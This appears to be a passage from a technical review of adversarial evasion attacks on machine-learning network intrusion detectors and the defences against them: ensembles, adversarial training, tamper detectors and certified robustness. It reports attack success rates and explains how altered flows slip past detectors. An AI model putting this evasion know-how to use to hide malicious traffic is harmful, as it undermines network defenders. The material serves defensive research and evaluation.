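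They then ran five attacks that use only the detector's verdicts. Each attack altered feature lists rather than packets and could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by up to 20% each. They tried to disguise 50,000 malicious flows and counted success as a share of all attempts, including flows that a model had already missed.

When single models had to separate malicious traffic from harmless traffic, the attacks succeeded 6.3% to 35.7% of the time. The researchers then combined the models so that the system raised an alert if any one of them did, and attacked the combined system directly. The success rate fell by an average of 17.1 percentage points on this task, and by 9.0 points when the models also had to identify the type of attack.

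The average does not show the large differences between types of traffic. The table gives success rates for the Boundary attack, which starts with a large change that evades the detector and then gradually makes the change smaller.

| Malicious traffic | MLP | CNN | C-LSTM | Alert-on-any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over FTP | 68.1% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.0% | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
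| Botnet | 40.2% | 0.7% | 40.9% | 0.3% |
| Infiltration | 56.0% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 55.4% |

Voting worked very well against password guessing because the models had different weaknesses. The CNN caught the altered FTP guesses, and the MLP caught the altered SSH guesses. Voting made almost no difference against infiltration, in which an attacker operates from inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem with infiltration to their removal of three time measurements that an attacker might affect, including the total time between the server's packets. When they restored this feature, detection of infiltration rose above 97%. All three models had missed the attack because they lacked the same information. Removing features that an attacker might change can therefore create a weakness that voting cannot fix unless at least one detector still has the missing information.

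The Boundary attack still succeeded against the vote 8.0% of the time. Infiltration made up only about a tenth of the test flows but accounted for roughly 5.8 of those 8.0 percentage points. If the models had failed independently, the attack's success rates of 35.6%, 20.1% and 35.0% against the individual models would have given a combined rate of only 2.5%.

The models also made the same mistakes on unaltered traffic. Each missed between 4.6% and 4.8% of attacks, and the combined system still missed 4.6%. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed only about 0.01%. The reported precision and detection rates imply that false positives rose only from about 0.6% to 0.7%, whereas independent errors would have nearly tripled them. Voting added so few false positives partly because the models wrongly flagged many of the same harmless flows.

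### How often altered traffic transfers between models

Zhang and colleagues also took samples that had fooled one model and tested them on the others:

| Built to fool | Tested on | Success, attack or harmless | Success, type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | CNN | 22% | 77% |
| MLP | C-LSTM | 29% | 40% |
| CNN | MLP | 70% | 43% |
| CNN | C-LSTM | 47% | 30% |
| C-LSTM | MLP | 46% | 90% |
| C-LSTM | CNN | 49% | 89% |

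Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. On the simpler task, 70% of the samples that fooled the CNN also fooled the MLP, but only 22% of those that fooled the MLP also fooled the CNN. In identifying the type of attack, an operator who replaced the C-LSTM with the MLP would still miss 90% of the samples built against the C-LSTM.

These rates apply when an attacker targets one model and hopes the same samples will fool the others. An attacker who can observe the detectors' combined verdict can search directly for samples that fool all of them.

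### Combining training examples

TIKI-TAKA includes a separate defence called ensemble adversarial training, in which each model trains on altered flows built against several models. Zhang and colleagues started with 250,000 malicious flows and attacked all three networks with three gradient methods. This produced about 3.45 million altered flows that evaded detection, which they added to the training data. The researchers let the methods alter any feature by up to 20%, even if no real traffic could match the result, because a defender cannot know which features an attacker will change.

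After retraining, attack success fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points on the simpler task and 6.7 points on identifying the type of attack. These averages cover the three models and their combined vote. The paper's charts show that the numbers are reductions, although its text describes them as the remaining success rates.

The defence also made one model, the C-LSTM, easier to evade. On the simpler task, the success rate of an attack called NES against it rose from 6.3% to 18.8%, which also weakened the vote. The combined system's precision fell from 0.964 to 0.943, which implies that false positives rose from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

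Retraining fixed the weaknesses of individual models more often than weaknesses the models shared. On the simpler task, 40% to 53% of the samples that had fooled a single model still fooled it after retraining. Of the samples that had fooled the models' combined vote, 82% still fooled it after retraining.

In *Def-IDS*, Wang, Pan and colleagues use "ensemble" to mean a combination of training methods for one network, not a vote among detectors. They add two kinds of example to the training data: samples from a generative network that imitates each class of traffic, and flows altered by four attacks, including FGSM.

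They tested the network on altered flows, half of them originally harmless, and measured the share it classified correctly. The ranges below cover the four attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on altered flows | Accuracy on unaltered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Generated samples only | 60–71% | 99.8% |
| Altered flows only | 92–93% | 96.3% |
| Both | 97–98% | 99.8% |

Without either defence, accuracy on the altered flows was between 33% and 43%. When the network also trained on altered flows, adding generated samples raised accuracy under attack by only a few points, but it prevented most of the drop in performance on ordinary traffic.

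The test favoured the defence because Wang and colleagues used the same four attacks for training and testing and limited changes to 2%. When they trained a network on altered flows from one attack, DeepFool, it correctly classified 92.5% of DeepFool samples but only 62.4% of FGSM samples. They also generated the altered flows using a substitute network, so the results may not hold for an attacker who targets the defended network directly.

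### Why studies disagree about voting

Lin, Pratama and colleagues (2022) report in *ELAT* that adversarial attacks reduced the average F1 score of single models from 0.93 to 0.29. An ensemble raised it to 0.80, adversarial training to 0.88, and both together to 0.91. They could also predict with 99.9% accuracy which models and defence a system used, so an attacker might be able to build a similar ensemble and practise on it.

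Alatawi found almost no benefit from ordinary voting. The ensembles combined nine models, seven of them based on decision trees, and all nine used the same features. Altered flows evaded single models 56% of the time on average. They evaded a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the models' scores 55% of the time, and a third ensemble, which used another model trained to combine the results, 52% of the time.

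Under PGD, 98% of altered flows evaded the ordinary ensembles, compared with 13% under JSMA, an attack that selects influential features to change. The ensembles included the substitute network on which Alatawi built the altered flows, but the other models should have been able to outvote it. The high success rate under PGD therefore suggests that most of them shared its weakness.

Combining a strong model with weaker ones can also lower accuracy. The three ensembles had an average balanced accuracy of 0.87 on a test set that included altered attacks. One of their members, a tree-based model called LightGBM, scored 0.91 by itself.

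Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble did much better, with an evasion rate of 3%, but it used only LightGBM models. It scored 0.98 on an index that combines detection performance with resistance to evasion, while a single adversarially trained LightGBM model scored 0.95. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the training and the choice of model.

Attackers can also design their changes to evade an ensemble from the start. In *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Tafreshian and Zhang (2024) altered attack flows with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising candidates. They used an ensemble of four conventional models to score how harmless each candidate looked. On NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, undefended ensembles of conventional models detected 5% to 6% of the altered attacks,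 and ensembles of deep-learning models detected 15% to 16%.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, reached a similar conclusion in a broader evaluation of security models on datasets that included CIC-IDS2017, malware and spam. They found that attackers who adapt to the defence can easily defeat simple ensembles. Their attackers could combine several attack methods or use changes that had worked against several models.

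Voting produced positive results in TIKI-TAKA and ELAT, and it can stop attacks that exploit a weakness in one model. However, an attacker can look for weaknesses that the models share.

### Whether different features make the difference

Separate networks offer little protection if one change to packet timing can make several of them score the traffic as more normal. Kitsune divides its features into groups and gives each group its own small network, but the few features that Han and colleagues exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups. They suggest that the grouping may even have helped the attacker by providing more groups to influence.

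Han and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of features from that of models. They attacked six models that used Kitsune's packet-based features, then the same types of model with flow features from CICFlowMeter. The table shows how much of the originally detected malicious traffic evaded each version.

| Model | Botnet, packet features | Botnet, flow features | DDoS, packet features | DDoS, flow features |
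|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's model | 99% | 39% | 56% | 32% |
| Logistic regression | 55% | 41% | 71% | 37% |
| Decision tree | 60% | 31% | 70% | 36% |
| Support vector machine | 40% | 85% | 80% | 41% |
| Neural network (MLP) | 45% | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Isolation forest | 34% | 37% | 18% | 26% |

Flow features reduced evasion in most cases, but they made the isolation forest easier to evade on both kinds of traffic. Evasion also varied by model, ranging from 34% for the isolation forest to 99% for Kitsune's model on botnet traffic with packet features.

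Han and colleagues attacked each detector separately, so these figures cannot show how well a combination would work. Two detectors that each miss 40% of altered attacks might miss the same ones or completely different ones.

Their test of attackers who did not know Kitsune's features provides some indirect evidence on whether a second detector would help. Optimising traffic for other features still hid most botnet packets from Kitsune, but only about a third of port-scan packets. A second detector with different features might therefore help considerably against altered port scans but much less against altered botnet traffic. An attacker who knew about both detectors could try to optimise the traffic for both.

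None of these studies isolates the benefit of giving detectors different features. Tafreshian and Zhang improved the features of their ensembles but saw better detection only after adding adversarial training. They did not test whether the gain came from differences between the detectors in each ensemble.

A direct test would compare two groups of three detectors that use the same type of model and the same training traffic. Each detector in the first group would read all the features, while each in the second would read a different set. Researchers would set both groups to the same overall false-positive rate and let an attacker optimise real traffic against each group as a whole. They would also need to report how many altered attacks fooled one, two or all three detectors.

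## Detectors that flag adversarial traffic

A defender can also leave the intrusion detector as it is and add a second test, called an adversarial-example detector, that looks for signs of tampering. In the earlier example, the password guess scored 0.91 unaltered and 0.30 with padding and delay, below the alert threshold of 0.80. The intrusion detector would miss the altered guess, but the system can still raise an alert if the second test flags it.

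A detector of adversarial traffic is not meant to flag unaltered attacks. Studies therefore usually count any flagged clean sample as a false positive, and the clean samples often include unaltered attacks as well as harmless traffic. So a 5% false-positive rate in these studies may not mean that the detector flags 5% of harmless traffic.

Some detectors learn from known adversarial examples. The developer runs several evasion attacks, labels the results as altered and trains a classifier to recognise them. Like adversarial training, this may work poorly against attacks the developer did not include.

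Other detectors need no adversarial examples or list of attacks. The developer measures some property of clean traffic, such as how far each flow lies from typical ones, and sets a threshold that few clean flows exceed. This approach depends on a correct assumption about how altered traffic differs from clean traffic.

### How MANDA works

*MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, looks for two signs that a sample has been tampered with. The first is that the main model's label doesn't match the group of known traffic the sample most resembles. The second is that adding a little random noise to the sample easily changes the label.

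For the first test, they assume that attacks and harmless traffic form clusters, or "manifolds", in feature space. A separate model starts from labelled samples and spreads their labels to nearby points and to points on the same structure. It then gives each new sample a probability of belonging to each class. If *p* is the pair of probabilities from the cluster model and *q* is the pair from the main model, the disagreement score is:

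score₁ = ‖*p*‖ + ‖*q*‖ − ‖*p* + *q*‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. Suppose the altered password guess still lies near other attacks, so *p* is 0.9 for attack and 0.1 for harmless, while *q* is 0.3 and 0.7. The score is 0.91 + 0.76 − 1.44, or about 0.22. For the unaltered guess, *q* is 0.91 and 0.09, so the two models agree and the score is almost zero.

For the second test, MANDA makes *N* copies of the sample, adds different random noise to each, and runs them all through the main model *F*:

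score₂ = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*F*(*x*ᵢ)‖ − (1/*N*) ‖Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ)‖

The score is zero if every copy gets the same probabilities, and about 0.20 if half the copies get 0.9 for attack and 0.1 for harmless while the other half get the reverse. A high score suggests the sample is close to the decision boundary, where the model's label switches from attack to harmless. Wang and colleagues expect adversarial examples to lie there because most evasion methods look for the smallest change that works.

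Each test can work alone, without adversarial examples, using a threshold that 95% of clean samples score below. To combine the tests, the developer has to generate adversarial examples from the training data, calculate both scores for these and for clean samples, and train a logistic regression model to separate the two groups.

### What MANDA detected

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the main model and can query MANDA but not see how it works. They altered feature lists, keeping categories such as protocol and service fixed. They limited each change to 5% of the feature's range and adjusted correlated features together. They call these problem-space attacks, but they did not build packets, and they acknowledge that some altered samples might be invalid or no longer work as attacks.

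On NSL-KDD, the main model separated denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic with 90.6% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, reduced accuracy to 42.7%. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each test detected at a 5% false-positive rate. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, and Artifact is an earlier detector from image recognition.

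| Test | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster disagreement alone | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Instability under noise alone | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA, both combined | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The paper's introduction gives MANDA's detection rate under CW as 98.41%, but the detailed results give 95.93%. In those results, 98.41% is the rate for the cluster test alone under BIM. The cluster test did slightly better than the full system against all three attacks, so the noise test did not improve detection at this false-positive rate.

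Artifact looked almost useless with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, but at 15% it detected more than 96% of the examples from each attack.

On CIC-IDS2017 (CICIDS in the paper), the main model also had to identify the type of attack. Wang and colleagues report that MANDA detected up to 98.50% of CW examples at a 5% false-positive rate. The next table shows how many clean samples each test wrongly flagged when it detected 95% of adversarial examples.

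| Test | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster disagreement alone | 9.1% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Instability under noise alone | 82.8% | 82.7% | 18.6% |
| MANDA, both combined | 6.7% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Artifact | 41.9% | 43.9% | 65.3% |

Here the combination did help, even though the noise test was very poor by itself. A model that distinguishes many types of attack has many decision boundaries, and the classes on either side may be close together or far apart. Noise large enough to reveal a sample near one boundary can push an ordinary sample across another. The noise test did much better when the main model had only two classes.

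### Attackers who make larger changes

Adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary only if the attacker stops soon after crossing it. Attackers who alter images usually have to stop there, but network attackers can often go further. If the attacker can tolerate more padding and longer delays, the detector's score for the traffic might fall from 0.30 to 0.05, and a little noise would then no longer change the label.

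Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of CW that keeps going until the main model's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the right class by a set gap. When they raised the gap from 10% to 80%, the noise test's AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.895. The cluster test's AUROC stayed at about 0.97 and MANDA's rose from 0.952 to 0.980, because a more confident wrong label conflicts more strongly with the cluster model.

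This attacker knows about the defence but tries to evade only the noise test. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against both parts by searching for a change that fools the main model, keeps the label stable and moves the sample towards the harmless cluster.

They argue that such a sample would no longer be an attack, because an adversarial example must keep the essential properties of its original class and so should remain near other malicious samples. That may be reasonable for a picture, whose pixels are what a person sees, but a flow record leaves out most of what makes traffic malicious. If padding and delay gave the password guess exactly the same record as a harmless login, the guess would still test a password, and both of MANDA's scores would match those of the harmless login.

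The attacker may not be able to get that close, since the server's rejection message and other server-side features could keep the record near other attacks. MANDA's strength therefore depends partly on which features the attacker can alter, and its detection rates against small changes do not show which ones those are. Similar assumptions have often failed in image recognition once attackers took the detector into account.

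Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) later tested MANDA in *NetDiffuser*. They used a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data by removing noise, to make altered flows look more like genuine ones. They report that this lowered MANDA's AUROC by as much as 0.267 compared with conventional attacks.

### Testing groups of flows first

A change that looks unremarkable in one flow may stand out across many. A single login that takes four seconds instead of two could easily be chance, but a few hundred logins that all take about two seconds longer than usual might be evidence of adversarial traffic. A statistical test can compare a group of samples with clean traffic and estimate how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

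*Defending The Defender* (2022) presents a two-step system. The first step uses such a test to flag groups that appear to contain adversarial examples, and the second uses a classifier to pick out the individual examples. On NSL-KDD, the first step was more than 95% accurate and the second more than 80%. Two attacks that need only the detector's decisions, Boundary and HopSkipJump, generated the adversarial examples from the dataset's feature records.

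The first step is more accurate but less informative to an operator, because a flagged group may contain many harmless flows. The classifier that separates these from the altered flows makes more mistakes, and it cannot catch an altered flow if the first step passes the whole group. Accuracy also combines missed examples with false positives, so neither accuracy figure shows how many clean flows the system would flag.

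*Defending The Defender* also reports that the system detects examples from an attacker who knows about the defence. The strength of this evidence depends on what the attacker tried. For example, an attacker might mix a few altered flows into much more normal traffic, so that the group as a whole barely changes. This would slow the attack, but a patient attacker may accept the delay.

### Separate detectors for separate features

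Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, develops three defences that learn from adversarial examples. Detect & Reject trains a detector to recognise and discard adversarial traffic, and Debicha tested it against examples transferred from another model. TAD places several detectors alongside a deep-learning model, reuses what that model has learned and combines the detectors' outputs. The third defence uses a set of small neural networks against altered botnet traffic.

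Debicha's experiments used feature records from public datasets, including NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017, and mainly measured detection rates rather than false positives. Debicha concludes that adversarial-example detectors are efficient, but that adding a second line of defence makes the system more complex.

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) use a design similar to the botnet defence to protect connected devices. Their attack moves a malicious flow's duration and its counts of client packets and bytes towards the averages for harmless traffic, then updates the totals and rates that depend on them. It stops when a substitute model classifies the flow as harmless. They describe this as manipulating traffic, but the algorithm changes lists of features.

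The defence has 13 sub-detectors, each of which uses one feature to estimate whether someone has altered the flow. It gives more weight to the sub-detectors that caught more adversarial examples in an earlier test, then combines their outputs using either a Bayesian rule or Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The sub-detectors were trained and tested on examples from the same attack.

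The table shows how many altered attacks the system detected with each of four main models. Each figure is an average over attacks built on four substitute models.

| Main model | No defence | Bayesian rule | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

Between 26% and 40% of altered attacks still got through, even though the defence had trained on this attack. In one case, the Bayesian version lowered detection from 50% to 39%. This is odd because a filter that only adds alerts should not lower detection.

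Giving each sub-detector only one feature may be part of the problem. Five of the 13 sub-detectors read features that the attack never changes, such as the server's packet count and the port numbers. They can learn that a flow resembles an attack, but not that someone has altered it. None of the 13 can detect that a flow's duration is unusual for its packet count, because that requires both numbers.

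Debicha and colleagues give no false-positive rate. The filter comes before the main model, so any harmless flow that it flags is a false alarm. This weakens their argument that the defence preserves performance on clean traffic because it leaves the main model unchanged. The weights could increase the number of false alarms, since they depend only on how many adversarial examples a sub-detector catches, and a sub-detector that flagged every flow would receive the highest weight.

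### Combining several warning signs

AMDS, the system by Olukola and Rahimi that uses disagreement between models as a warning sign, adds two other signals. The three signals are:

- **Disagreement:** how much the probabilities from six models differ.
- **Entropy:** how uncertain the models' combined prediction is.
- **Anomaly:** how far the sample lies from typical harmless traffic, taking into account how the features normally vary together.

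The system scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them with weights that sum to 1. It chooses the weights based on the likely type of attack. If the anomaly signal is above 0.5, it uses weights suited to attacks that shift the traffic's overall statistics. Otherwise, it uses weights suited to gradient attacks such as FGSM.

Olukola and Rahimi used seven attacks to alter feature lists from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They had tuned the weights on six of these attacks, and they set the alert threshold to flag 10% of clean samples. AUROC averaged 0.942 across all seven.

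In the robustness tests, however, AMDS flagged only 2.4% of FGSM samples, 1.8% of PGD samples and 14.0% of samples from a weaker form of PGD at its actual threshold. A system that flagged 10% of samples at random would catch 10% of adversarial samples and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones.

AMDS skips the suspicion test when the models agree confidently, which may partly explain the low flagging rates. The undefended group of models was still about 95% accurate in the FGSM and PGD tests, so it probably classified many of the unflagged samples correctly. But the low rates are hard to reconcile with an AUROC above 0.94.

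The tests with a defence-aware attacker are also weak evidence. Olukola and Rahimi ran two attacks that used full knowledge of AMDS to try to fool the models while lowering the suspicion score. Neither attack lowered the score. The stronger one had a reported success rate of 4.2%, but the undefended models were 95.8% accurate against the same attack, compared with 94.4% for AMDS. The attack would have failed about as often without the defence, so the test shows little about whether the defence works.

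AMDS did help with one kind of change, random noise added to every feature. In Olukola and Rahimi's tests, accuracy on this noisy traffic was 83.8% with AMDS and 54.5% with ordinary voting, but AMDS lowered accuracy on clean traffic from 98.3% to 96.3%. On UNSW-NB15, where the attacks had a much larger effect, AMDS did not improve overall accuracy.

### Treating altered attacks as their own class

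Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble also detects adversarial examples, because it has a separate class for them alongside normal traffic and ordinary attacks. It was trained on feature lists altered by each of the eight attacks used in the test.

Of the eight attacks, only ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's scores, produced samples that evaded detection, and 27% of its samples did so. A second classifier, which tries to identify the attack behind each adversarial example, was right 97% of the time. This suggests that each attack leaves recognisable traces in the feature lists, which makes the task easier than recognising an unfamiliar attack. Alatawi notes that the system can only choose among the eight attacks it knows.

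Alatawi does not give a separate false-positive rate, but the balanced accuracy of 0.98 implies that the system mislabelled at most about 6% of normal traffic. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class labelled correctly, averaged over the three classes, so the figure would reach 6% only if all the errors were in normal traffic. Alatawi did not test the system against an attacker who knew about the defence.

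### Looking for altered packet timing

A detector can also focus on the measurements that a particular attack changes. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) presents two detectors for an attack called PANDA, which turns 235 consecutive packets into a square black-and-white image with one row per packet. PANDA changes only the first 32 columns, which encode the time since the previous packet. The other 203 encode addresses, ports and length.

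The main model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless traffic. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests an attack. The first detector measures how much of the error falls in the timing columns:

*S* = error in the timing columns / total error

If the error were spread evenly, *S* would be 32/235, or about 0.136. The detector flags the traffic if *S* reaches 0.160. The second detector is a smaller autoencoder that reads only packet timing and flags sequences it reconstructs badly. Neither detector trains on adversarial examples, but the designer of either must know that the attack changes timing.

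| Detector | Altered sequences detected | Clean sequences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of error in timing columns | 38,947 of 39,058 | 2 of 39,058 |
| Timing autoencoder | 1,323 of 1,342 | 1 of 1,342 |

These are by far the lowest false-positive rates in this group of studies, but the clean sequences seem to include unaltered attacks, so the rates may not describe harmless traffic alone. The results also varied between devices. On traffic from one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered scans for running services.

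The first detector was tested on images in memory that had not been converted back into packets. For the second, Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packet files and read it back in, which made the test more realistic but undid most of the attack. Packet files store times in whole microseconds and in increasing order, and after these corrections the main model's error returned almost to its original level. The second detector therefore mostly caught altered traffic that no longer evaded the main model.

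Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker does not know about either detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detectors could optimise against them, or could change other parts of the packets without changing the timing.

### What an operator does with a flagged flow

An image classifier can leave a suspicious image unlabeled, but a network operator still has to decide whether to let flagged traffic continue. The flag alone does not show whether an attack is under way.

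Bunzel and Siwakoti describe two ways to combine the main model with a second test. In series, the second test checks only the traffic that the main model considers harmless. In parallel, both check all traffic, which counts as harmless only if neither flags it. Both arrangements flag the same traffic, but the series version needs less computation.

Wang and colleagues instead put their test before the main model, as do Debicha and colleagues. If such a system discards flagged flows, an analyst never learns how the main model would have classified them. Keeping both results would be more useful. AMDS, for example, reports the suspected type of attack along with the warning, which gives an analyst somewhere to start. Alatawi's system names the evasion method, which is less helpful because an example's resemblance to FGSM does not reveal what the attacker was trying to do.

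A second test also adds false alarms. If the main model wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless flows and the second test wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the operator gets 100 false alarms from the first and 495 from the second. The total of 595 is almost six times what the main model produces alone. As with voting, a fair test would compare the two together with the main model alone, its threshold lowered until it also produces 595 false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison for MANDA.

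At these rates, automatic blocking could cut off one harmless connection in 20. It may also come too late, because a detector that reads finished flow records can't flag the password guess until after the server has answered it. The operator could still block later connections from the same machine.

Speed is less of a problem for the tests themselves. MANDA takes about 0.26 milliseconds per sample, or roughly 3,800 samples a second if it processes them one at a time. The 13 sub-detectors take about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier.

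A milder response is to save the packets from flagged flows and look for other evidence, such as a rise in rejected logins. The operator could also wait until the same machine triggers several flags. If each harmless login had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, only about 1% of harmless machines would get three or more flags in ten logins. A program whose altered guesses were each flagged 95% of the time would almost always get at least three flags in ten guesses. But false flags are unlikely to be independent, because a machine with a slow or unusual connection may look suspicious every time it logs in.

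## Proving that bounded traffic changes cannot alter a verdict

Experiments show how a defence performs against the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack may still beat it. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a whole set of changes. If *g* is the detector, *x* is a feature list and *S* is the set of changes, a certificate for *x* proves that:

*g*(*x* + δ) = *g*(*x*) for every δ in *S*

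Suppose the detector flags the original password guess, and *S* contains every feature change that up to 1,000 bytes of padding can cause. Then no padding within that limit can hide the guess.

A certificate guarantees that bounded changes won't alter the verdict, but not that the verdict is right. If the detector already mistakes a password guess for a harmless login, it will keep making that mistake under any change the certificate covers. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of samples that the detector classifies correctly and whose certificates cover changes of at least a given size.

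### Randomised smoothing

Most certificates for traffic detectors come from randomised smoothing, which works with almost any model:

1. The software makes many copies of the feature list and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies every copy.
3. The most common verdict becomes the detector's verdict.
4. The software estimates the probability of the most common verdict, *p*_A, and of the runner-up, *p*_B, with a margin for sampling error.
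5. It calculates a radius *R* within which the verdict cannot change.

The blog post *certified robustness* (2025) gives the formula for the radius, which comes from work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019:

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.9 and *p*_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

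Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how far the probability of the original verdict can fall. With two classes, that probability cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In this example, a change of length 0.3 could lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. A change of length 0.64 could lower it to 0.5, and the original verdict might lose its majority.

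More noise can give a larger radius but makes unaltered traffic harder to classify. The guarantee applies only to the majority verdict, so the operator has to classify noisy copies of each live flow instead of classifying the flow once.

### What a radius means in bytes and seconds

Suppose the detector reads the four features used earlier to illustrate the small ball, with the same invented standard deviations of 2,000 client bytes, 5,000 server bytes, 4 seconds of duration and 3,000 bytes per second. A radius of 0.64 would cover a change of 1,280 client bytes or 2.56 seconds if nothing else changed. But padding and delay also change the byte rate, and the radius limits the combined distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, each measured in standard deviations.

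| Change to the guess | Client bytes | Duration | Byte rate | Distance | Within 0.64? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes of padding | +0.50 | 0 | +0.17 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Two-second delay | 0 | +0.50 | −0.33 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Both | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | No |

The certificate covers either change alone but not both together. The detector might still catch the combined version, but there is no guarantee.

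The same radius covers a cut of up to 3,200 server bytes, more than the server sends. Proving robustness to impossible changes like this one can shrink the radius for padding and delay, because noise in the server's features may give the copies different verdicts.

### A separate radius for each feature

A detector may be sensitive to small changes in one feature and barely react to large changes in another. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature its own noise level. If *w*_*i* is the multiplier for feature *i* and *r* is the radius for standard noise, the certificate covers a change of up to *w*_*i* · *r* in that feature when no other feature changes.

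BARS learns the multipliers by moving the noisy copies, both misclassified and correctly classified, towards the decision boundary. It then adjusts the overall amount of noise until the average radius stops growing.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on Kitsune, on CADE, which looks for unfamiliar classes of traffic, and on ACID, a traffic classifier. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows average radii, with misclassified samples counted as zero, and the time BARS took to certify the whole batch.

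| System and traffic | Samples | Radius, ordinary smoothing | Radius, BARS | Time, BARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, harmless traffic in a botnet capture | 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.421 | 20 s |
| CADE, password guessing over SSH | 2,346 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 3 s |
| ACID, password guessing over FTP | 3,148 | 0.111 | 0.151 | 13 s |
| ACID, botnet | 5,646 | 0.342 | 0.511 | 23 s |

BARS took about 20 milliseconds per sample for Kitsune and between 1.5 and 4 milliseconds for the others. An exact verification method, β-CROWN, took nearly three hours on the Kitsune samples.

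The Kitsune result provides little evidence about evasion. BARS certifies only the traffic that Kitsune classifies as harmless, because Wang and colleagues assume that attacks lie far from the decision boundary. The certificate therefore guarantees that small changes to harmless traffic won't cause false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that Kitsune will detect altered attacks. Han and colleagues showed that attackers can cross that boundary when they hid up to 99% of botnet packets from Kitsune.

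The average radius can also be misleading, because it treats all features equally. A detector could have a large average radius because it tolerates big changes in the server's replies, even if a short delay can change its verdict.

BARS had practical benefits besides the certificates. Retraining CADE on harmless traffic with BARS noise cut its false-positive rate from 3.5% to 1.9% without causing it to miss any attacks. Ordinary smoothing noise cut the rate only to 2.7%.

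Wang and colleagues also used the radius to detect tampering. Altered botnet flows that ACID mistook for harmless traffic tended to have small radii. Flagging flows classified as harmless if their radius was below 0.15 caught all of the altered ones, and about 95% of the flagged flows were altered. But the attack did not try to increase the radius, and an attacker who pushes flows further past the boundary might avoid detection, as with MANDA's noise test.

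### Adding noise only to features the attacker controls

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to features that the attacker controls directly, such as client packet counts. Li tested this on two language models with 8 billion parameters, LLaMA3 and Qwen3, which read flow features as text. The table shows certified accuracy with σ at 0.25. The first two columns of results use a radius of 0.05, and the last uses a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature at once.

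| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Training with noisy copies | Noisy copies, every feature changed by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LLaMA3 | 21% | 76% | 69% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33% | 82% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | – | 4% | 3% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | – | 10% | 4% |

The models had to be trained on noisy traffic. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, two noisy copies of each training flow were not enough. With four copies, certified accuracy at the 0.05 radius rose to 76% for LLaMA3 and 69% for Qwen3.

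On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LLaMA3's certified accuracy was 76% with noise in only the controllable features and 4% with noise in all features. This gap overstates the benefit of choosing the right features, because the model had trained only with the first kind of noise. Compared with models trained with noise in every feature, the advantage was between 4 and 19 percentage points. Adding noise to a random set of the same number of features worked about as well.

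These certificates cover small changes. With the standard deviations assumed above, a radius of 0.05 would be 100 client bytes or 0.2 seconds. Many flows had larger radii, with a median of 0.456 in several tests. That is the largest radius that can be proved with 200 noisy copies at this noise level, even if every copy gets the same verdict, so using more copies might have given larger radii.

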